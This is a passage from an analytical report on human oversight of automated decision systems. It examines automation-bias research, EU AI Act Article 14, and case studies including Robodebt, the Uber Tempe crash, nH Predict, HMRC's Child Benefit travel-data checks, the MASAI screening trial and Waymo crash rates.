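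Skitka's training results suggest that awareness helps but is not enough. Students who were told about the problem followed about a third fewer false instructions but did not miss fewer events. Article 14 also generally requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's experiment, but this is weak evidence against the rule, because those pairs watched the same aid together and were less independent than two people who judge a match without seeing each other's answers.

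Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and some of them to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Organisations therefore have more time to find out whether their reviewers can do what the article requires.

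Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that most reviewers can catch confident errors. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the EU's data protection law does. Others emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" human review. Green found that lawmakers rarely cited evidence that people could perform the prescribed oversight. Policy documents that cited research on how people work with algorithms usually expressed reservations, especially about over-reliance.

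He argues that this produces two harms. Reviewers fail to catch the errors, yet their presence makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm it might otherwise have rejected. Their presence also gives vendors and agencies someone else to blame. If a clerk had approved Ana's refusal, the agency could call it a human mistake, even though the clerk saw no score and had a minute to decide.

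Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He doesn't propose letting algorithms decide without reviewers.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but read the research as mixed. They cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and studies of what helps them do so. In their view, the evidence shows that oversight fails when a reviewer lacks power, knowledge, attention or motivation, and a law can require an organisation to provide these. The cardiology trial and the doubling of rejections in Shaw and Nave's third experiment support this view. Even in that experiment, though, participants followed most of the wrong answers they received.

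Another reply is that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. Sterz and colleagues note the hope that people will handle unusual cases better than a system does and apply social and ethical norms that it lacks. Most of the experiments used tasks with a known right answer, so they provide little evidence about whether a clerk would treat a claimant's unusual circumstances more fairly. Green's criticism also applies only to people who judge an output when an algorithm produces it, not to a reviewer who examines a month of decisions and finds that claimants with common names win most of their appeals.

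These replies weaken the claim that reviewers can't do the job, but Green's demand for evidence still stands. An agency could meet it by mixing high-scoring matches it knows are wrong into its clerks' ordinary cases and counting how many the clerks stop.

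## What inquiries and accident reports found

Organisations usually discover a wrong decision only after it has done harm, whereas researchers running an experiment know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors. The most detailed accounts of how harmful decisions came about are from public inquiries, accident investigators and courts. Four questions make these cases easier to compare: what was uncertain, whether the system represented that uncertainty, who could have noticed it, and which outside source could have resolved it.

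### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who appeared to have under-reported their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it. The scheme used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to calculate each debt, and gave no indication of how likely the amount was to be right.

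Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains that benefit recipients in Australia report their income every fortnight, and that their payment for that fortnight may fall once their income passes a threshold. The tax office instead held records of what each employer said it had paid over a year or part of a year.

According to the commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, the scheme's software compared the income an employer reported with the income a person had declared. The department asked the person to explain any difference. If no adequate explanation arrived, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over every fortnight in the period, often a full year of 26 fortnights.

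Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, and dividing this by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight. Under the rule, she therefore appears to have A$500 of undeclared income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, although she earned none of it while claiming.

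The amount she appears to owe depends on the benefit's income test. If, for example, the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The scheme's automatic 10% penalty would raise the demand to A$2,860, although she actually owes nothing.

A second woman earns A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefits for the same 13 fortnights and declares nothing, so she has left out A$6,500. Both women's tax records show A$13,000, so the rule calculates the same debt for both, but that debt is correct only for the second woman. The uncertainty is epistemic, and a few payslips showing when each woman earned her money would remove it.

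Spreading income evenly might have been a tolerable guess for people with steady jobs, but many people on benefits don't have them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which describes an analysis prepared for the commission, gives the example of students, whose earnings are unlikely to be level across a tax year because it doesn't coincide with the academic year.

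For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records and selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the records still differed, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. Officers used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income. Robodebt removed most of this work. The tax figure was now enough to raise a debt, and the recipient had to disprove it.

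That was often impossible. The department was pursuing debts from about five years earlier, while its own website advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. Many former recipients had moved since the department last recorded their address. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online.

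In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The rule treated silence as acceptance that earnings were steady, so the department could expect most of its debts to rest on averaging. Replying did not always prevent averaging. The first letter asked people to confirm the employer's figure, and many did so because it was correct for the year, with no warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 recipients.

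The planners also seem to have assumed that unreviewed files would resemble those officers had reviewed. They had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years and expected to recover money on a similar scale. But officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each year, and the commission thought these had probably produced most of the money. This is a form of distribution shift. A discrepancy is better evidence of a debt in a file that an experienced officer has selected than in one nobody has looked at.

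The scheme also expanded quickly. In September 2016, it went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files officers had once reviewed in a year. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* puts the number of people affected between November 2016 and March 2017 at 200,000 or more.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. According to Gizmodo Australia, he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. This was true only in the sense that the software could do the arithmetic. The department's information often didn't include when people had earned their money, so correct arithmetic didn't guarantee that a debt existed.

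The same investigation came close to the right remedy. According to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017), its recommendations included telling people that debts based on averaged income may be less accurate than debts based on actual income, which would have acknowledged the uncertainty. It also recommended that the department do more to find out people's actual income, because it had the legal powers to do so. This would have removed much of the uncertainty by bringing back the employer enquiries.

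### Doubt, illegality and ignored warnings

Robodebt was also unlawful, which is a separate fault. The Social Security Act based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. If parliament had changed the law to allow averaging, the debts would have been lawful, but the two women in the example would still have received the same demand. A letter stating that a debt had a 50% chance of being correct would have acknowledged the uncertainty, but the department would still have had no right to the money. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged figures could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over the same period.

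By then the department had known of the problem for years. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and a policy adviser warned that debts calculated that way might be wrong. A minute to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would need changing. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income.

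More warnings followed after the letters went out. In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media reported many cases of debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister specifically about averaging. In unpublished decisions, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but continued the scheme. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft never became a final opinion.

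The scheme changed only when recipients challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019, the court declared in the *Amato* case that averaged income information was not enough for a decision-maker to conclude that a debt existed. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

From early 2017 at the latest, the main failure was that officials did not act on the written warnings they had. Much of the damage probably came after that point. In January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts, and 381,000 people eventually received refunds, although the two figures don't count quite the same group. A confidence score beside each debt probably would not have changed what the department did, since legal advice had not. A plain warning might have helped recipients more, because they could not tell from the notice how the department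 had calculated the debt or that it was based on a guess.

Robodebt is good evidence that a fixed rule can turn missing information into a precise sum. It is weaker evidence that unacknowledged uncertainty alone causes damage on this scale, because officials kept the scheme running after they learned of the fault.

The commission recommended that departments using automated decisions explain them in plain language, provide a clear path to review, and publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit such systems. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report by Tin Tức, described a bill that MP Kate Chaney had introduced in September 2026. Australia had still not adopted a general legal framework when the report was published.

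That report also covers a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The centre found that the tool often underestimates what people need, and that assessors are not allowed to correct it. If so, the assessors are in a worse position than the clerks at the benefits agency, because they can see the error but have no power to stop it.

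### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

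| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
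| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 44 miles per hour, it needed about 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, and the software had been tracking her for more than twice that long. But its classification of her and its prediction of her path remained uncertain.

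The changing labels were a sign that the software was uncertain about the object, but it did not use them as one. Each new label replaced the old one and usually brought a new predicted path. When the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, so its predictions did not account for several seconds in which the woman had been moving towards the car's lane.

The label "other" was the closest the software came to recording uncertainty about what an object was. Yet the software assigned no goal to unknown objects, treated them as stationary, and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It therefore made its most definite assumptions about movement for the objects it could identify least. A cautious design would have slowed the car in response to that uncertainty.

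The model itself also had a gap, comparable to Robodebt's assumption of steady earnings. The software's design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted that the pedestrian would do so only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing this way, and the company trained operators to watch for them, so the people running the tests knew about the hazard.

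The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay whenever avoiding a crash would take hard braking. The car travelled almost 19 metres during this delay, which was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The system was not designed to alert the operator when the delay began.

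After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Braking that hard could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually.

In terms of Chow's rule, this was a deferral, but the operator did not know that the decision had been passed to her. She would have had to notice the danger on her own, and she was looking at her phone, which had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the crash and lasted five seconds. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

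The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. This is close to the outcome Green warned about, in which the presence of a reviewer shifts attention from the system to the person. But the NTSB also explained why the operator stopped watching. She had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times, and the agency cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

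Uber had reason to know that operators might use their phones on duty. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had used their phones against its rules, and dismissed nine of them. Cameras in the cars recorded every operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of employees per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The second employee had mainly made notes on a laptop, but could also have noticed the pedestrian or the operator's phone use.

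The car had another safeguard, a Volvo system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, but it shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

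That result comes from the manufacturer and assumes ideal sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably too high. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, obtained a similar result on a closed track with a real car and a dummy. The Volvo system was a good external check because it used separate radar and software, and nothing suggests that it would have discarded her tracking history each time Uber's system reclassified her. It was also already in the car. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept the Volvo system on, which suggests that the technical obstacle had never been very large.

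### nH Predict

A third case concerns health insurance in the United States, and courts have not yet established its facts. UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict in managing post-hospital care for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. Patients and their families sued in 2023. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) summarises their complaint as alleging that the companies used the tool to make decisions against patients and so broke the terms of their insurance.

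Suppose a tool of this kind predicts that a patient will need 16.6 days of care in a nursing home. The decimal makes the number look exact, but the prediction would be the same whether similar patients left between days 15 and 18 or between days 5 and 40. If 16.6 is the median, half of them needed longer. An insurer that plans to stop paying on day 17 needs to know the spread and, above all, how this patient is doing on day 16.

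If managers also judged staff by how closely actual stays matched the prediction, staff would have a reason to disregard signs that a patient needed more time. The records would become misleading too, because a patient who goes home on day 17 when payment stops looks the same in the data as one who recovered by day 17. The tool would appear more accurate the more strictly people followed it, and a calibration test on those records would not reveal the problem.

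An insurer can reply that doctors make the decisions and use the estimate only as a guide, but that is part of the dispute in this lawsuit. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plan documents promised that clinicians would decide, and the plaintiffs say the use of nH Predict broke that promise. A doctor's signature would not settle whether the doctor made the decision, because radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions. It would help to know how often doctors departed from the estimate, and whether they first examined the patient or read current notes from the nursing home. Those notes are the obvious outside source, because the staff who write them see the patient every day.

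The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group opposed the plaintiffs' request for internal documents, but a magistrate judge granted much of the request in March 2026. According to HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026), the order covers how the algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, but does not decide who is right.

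In August 2026, the plaintiffs and UnitedHealth were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). For now, the case mainly shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out whether a system represented its uncertainty, since the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit and a court order to get even this far.

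### How much a case report can prove

Unlike an experiment, an inquiry can follow a single error through an organisation. The NTSB's timeline revealed to people outside Uber that the software discarded its tracking history whenever a label changed. The royal commission made it more widely known that somebody chose to leave a phone number out of a letter. Because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses, they can also establish which warnings existed and who received them.

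Inquiries and accident reports can't establish how often such errors happen. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in two million, and even that range understates the uncertainty, since the NTSB looked at this route only because someone had died there. The death count also excludes cases where the software lost track of a pedestrian but the pedestrian stepped back or an attentive operator avoided them, and nobody opens an inquiry into those cases.

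Someone reading Uber's earlier record in early 2018 would not have found the fault either, and would have worried about other drivers instead. Uber's test cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the test car struck something in only two.

The Robodebt figures are much larger, but they are not an error rate. The government refunded or cancelled debts because income averaging could not support them, and some of the people affected may have owed something. To learn how many did, it would have had to collect the payslips that the scheme was designed to do without. Comparing the scheme with the old manual reviews would also require the error rate of those reviews, since officers can misread a file too.

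Hindsight can also distort these findings. Investigators start from the harm and work backwards, so every ignored memo looks decisive. A large department receives many warnings, most of which come to nothing, and a report on one disaster seldom counts those. This concern applies somewhat to the Tempe crash, where the company was weighing real technical problems against each other. It applies less to Robodebt, where the warnings were specific, came from the department's own lawyers as well as outsiders, and could easily have been tested by asking a few employers for payslips.

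Case reports are better at identifying a missing safeguard than at measuring how much it would have helped. Uber's one-second delay before braking was meant to prevent sudden braking for hazards that weren't there, which can also cause crashes, though the delay looks indefensible after a death that it may have helped to cause. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at up to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 44.

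## Field comparisons: what changes when a check or a person is removed

Inquiries seldom show how much difference a missing safeguard would have made. Occasionally, though, an organisation runs nearly the same procedure with a check and then without it, and counts the results both times. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, did this unintentionally in 2024 and 2025, when it looked for families who had moved abroad but were still claiming Child Benefit.

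About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which normally requires claimants to live in the UK. A family may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so HMRC relies on parents to report that they have left. To find parents who don't, it arranged to use travel records held by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened.

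The travel records come mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The UK doesn't collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems that the Home Office uses for sharing. Before the two departments matched any names, the Home Office told HMRC that the records could not establish where anyone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries, so both had acknowledged the uncertainty.

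### The pilot and the rollout

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these, for example because the claimant had died. Experienced compliance staff then looked for the rest in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax.

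If the payroll records showed that a claimant had kept a UK job during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the match and the payments continued. Staff had to use some judgement, because a pension or a salary from an international employer can look like a UK job. The check removed 527 matches, or 12% of the original total. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended the claimants' payments at once and asked for proof of residence.

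The payroll check was useful because an employer's wage report doesn't depend on whether an airline recorded a return flight. It could not clear everyone, because PAYE leaves out the self-employed. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, self-employed people and those living on benefits make up most of the cases.

For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit enquiries. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the reason as "to streamline the process". HMRC's operational and policy staff had decided to move the check at a workshop in May. An internal audit later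 found that nobody had formally assessed the risk and that no single senior official was in charge of the scheme.

By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that those affected included a woman whose child had a seizure at the departure gate and another who was in intensive care when her flight left.

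HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions: software matched the records, but staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and assessed the evidence that parents sent in. Yet all 23,794 of these enquiries began with a suspension, so the staff don't seem to have spared anyone at that stage. They had the travel match but had not checked the payroll record that might have contradicted it. The comparison is between experienced staff with an outside source and temporary staff without one, so it can't separate the effect of the experience from that of the source.

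### Comparing like with like

HMRC reported that 61% of the pilot's enquiries concerned ineligible families. That figure excludes matches the payroll check had already removed, whereas the rollout's enquiries included families the same check would have cleared. To make the two stages comparable, the National Audit Office counted every match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

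| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot had 2,245 ineligible families, equal to 61% of the 3,656 enquiries and 54% of the 4,183 matches. In the rollout, ineligible families fell to 38% of matches.

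Postponing the payroll check can't explain this fall, because both totals include the families whom the check removed, and the timing of a check doesn't change where anyone lives. The effect of postponing it appears in the share of matches that led to a wrongful suspension, which rose from 34% in the pilot to 59% in the rollout. About 22 points of that 25-point increase come from the 5,327 families whom HMRC cleared through payroll records only after stopping their money. This estimate is approximate because the later check was simpler than the original and more favourable to claimants.

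Something else must explain why fewer of the matches were ineligible, possibly the period that the travel data covered. The pilot used absences from the previous 12 months, but the rollout used five years. A longer period probably brings in more people who left and came back, and in some cases the child had not been born at the time of the absence. HMRC hadn't planned this change and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC couldn't tell from the figure it was watching that the cases were different.

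The longer letters probably had the opposite effect. HMRC sent an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions to travellers to European Economic Area countries, who it believes were the majority. It stopped payments to people who didn't reply, so an eligible parent who gave up on the form would count as ineligible. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, which suggests that some eligible parents did lose their payments.

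HMRC attributes the difference to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents, from late October 2025. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the check easier to pass. But for the rollout to match the pilot's 54%, about 3,800 more families would have to be ineligible. If they were all among the 8,829 whom HMRC cleared after an enquiry, more than four in ten of those decisions would be wrong. The telephone procedure may explain part of the difference, but it would have to be remarkably lax to explain all of it. HMRC could test this by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

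### How many families lost money wrongly

Published counts of the eligible families range from "over 8000" to more than 17,000. The highest count, which HMRC reported to Parliament in January 2026, appears in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The latest count is in Marks (2026), a letter from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

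| Count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC, end of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| HMRC, end of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| HMRC, March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| National Audit Office, April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| HMRC, 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The first count was wrong because HMRC had included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to the summary of an earlier letter from Marks in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office's figure for ineligible families is lower than HMRC's for the same month mainly because it treats 507 reopened cases as undecided. The "over 8000" figure comes from a press notice in which the National Audit Office evidently counted only the 8,829 families cleared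 after an enquiry. It leaves out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check, who had also lost their payments. The best current figure is about 14,400 families, or 61% of the closed cases.

The corrected figures also show that an early error rate can be misleading. At the end of December, only 8% of closed cases were ineligible, but by the end of February the figure was 41%. Parents who still lived in the UK had good reason to reply quickly. Many of those who had left presumably never replied, and HMRC could close their cases only after the deadlines had passed. Anyone who judged the scheme in December would have thought it almost useless. Officials made the opposite mistake in mid-November, when they still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. That estimate was close to the pilot's result, although the process had changed.

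Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of eligible Child Benefit recipients, and that proving their eligibility would be a small burden. The first estimate was correct, since the 14,400 eligible families affected were about 0.2% of all recipients. But they were also three fifths of the families whose payments HMRC stopped, and that is the proportion that matters when deciding whether to stop a payment before asking any questions.

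### Errors that clustered in Northern Ireland

Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from a local airport but return through Dublin and cross the land border, where nobody records them. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland, and Marks reports that 744 were eligible. The travel match was therefore wrong for about 90% of these families, compared with about 60% elsewhere.

These are clustered high-confidence errors, like the white dogs that Lakkaraju and colleagues described. The system had no confidence score, but HMRC treated every match as strong enough to stop a payment. The problem hardly shows in the overall figures, because excluding Northern Ireland would raise the ineligible share of the rollout by only about one percentage point.

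The pilot could probably have exposed the fault if someone had separated its results by region. If the same proportion of its matches came from Northern Ireland, there were about 145 of them, enough to notice a 90% error rate. HMRC had a reason to check Northern Ireland because it knew that the travel data had gaps for journeys within the Common Travel Area, which covers the UK and Ireland. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC analyse how the risk of fraud and error varies between groups of claimants.

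When HMRC restarted the scheme, it excluded Northern Irish families who had travelled to Ireland. It also excluded those who had travelled elsewhere, but included them again in April 2026 after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. The data was faulty for only one kind of journey, so HMRC didn't need to stop using it for the whole region.

### Savings and the redesign

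HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. The estimate is gross, so it doesn't subtract the cost of staff or of handling 22,500 calls from affected families. Both figures work out at a little over £6,000 per ineligible family, so the shortfall came from the number of ineligible families, which was about 9,500 instead of the 20,475 HMRC had expected. The number was lower partly because HMRC stopped opening new cases in October.

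The saving is a good reason to use travel data, but not to skip the payroll check. If staff had done that check first, HMRC would have lost savings only on ineligible families whom the payroll records wrongly cleared, for example because a parent had moved abroad but stayed on a British employer's payroll. It would also have had thousands fewer cases to handle.

HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check at the end of October 2025, within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, and trained its new staff to do it. They finished checking all open cases by 14 November. This makes the original reason for dropping the check harder to accept, though the simplified version required less judgement.

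The scheme restarted in March 2026 with the payroll check restored at the beginning. It also now uses data on ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys as well as flights. Families have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC also cut the initial form to 15 questions and lets people send evidence online. It began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case.

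HMRC had defended immediate suspension partly because it would prompt people to make contact. Giving up that pressure seems to cost little. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children, paying them for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated saving, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. With that extra month, most of the 14,400 eligible families might have kept their payments while they replied.

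Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed since the restart were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. But the 39% includes families whom the late payroll check cleared, and the new process removes such families before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's figure is about 51%, so the new figure is no better so far. It may still rise, because eligible families tend to reply first and HMRC had closed only about a sixth of its 4,100 new cases by late July. The clearer gain is that a wrongly matched family now gets a letter before it loses any money.

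HMRC originally forecast that the scheme would save £350 million over five years, but now expects it to save less. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to lengthen the period in which it looks for absences, with safeguards against repeat enquiries and against absences that predate the claim. This change resembles the unplanned one that may have lowered the rollout's success rate, so it is worth testing separately in a small trial.

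Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called HMRC's approach "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). The Public Accounts Committee has announced a further inquiry, with written evidence due by 3 July 2026 (*HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*, 2026). The committee may be interested in a gap in the approval process. The cross-government board that approved the wider use of the data had reviewed the pilot, but HMRC didn't tell the board that it was about to drop the payroll check, and the rules didn't require HMRC to do so after the pilot. The board now asks every organisation with this kind of data agreement to declare changes once a year.

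### One radiologist instead of two

Removing a person can also go well. Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The randomised MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could choose which scans need both. It assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual double reading or to a procedure in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

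Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists using it found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. False-positive rates were nearly the same, at 1.5% with the new procedure and 1.4% with double reading.

The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, is a better test of the procedure's safety than the increase in cancers found at screening. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and the software could have been steering radiologists away from more dangerous ones. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers in the group with AI and 93 in the group without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

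The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the procedure passed, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of HMRC's pilot and rollout, because the women were assigned to the two procedures at random. It still doesn't isolate the effect of removing the second radiologist, because the software also helped with the first reading. A gain from its marks on the images may have hidden a loss from having fewer readers. The trial also used a single AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. In Dratsch's experiment, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, so a clinic with junior staff might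 get a worse result.

The software's score decided only whether a second person looked at the scan. If a scan with a score of 2 showed a cancer, the software had made a high-confidence error, but a radiologist still had a chance to see the cancer. In HMRC's rollout, a false travel match led directly to a suspension.

### Cars without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared the taxis' crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval ran from a 39% to a 99% reduction.

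The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, but Waymo employees wrote it. That is a reason for caution about the choices behind the comparison, such as how to adjust for minor crashes that human drivers never report. The counts of Waymo's crashes are easier to trust because US regulators require the company to report them, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars operate, so the result applies to those roads and conditions.

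Deaths are too rare for this comparison. The US has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, a rate at which fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles. The injury evidence, however, is much better than the evidence on Uber's test cars, and it counts against the idea that a person at the wheel always makes a car safer.

### When every system asks for help at once

Waymo still relies on people in some situations. When a car's software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a request for confirmation to a remote employee, who can usually answer quickly. Systems should acknowledge uncertainty in this way.

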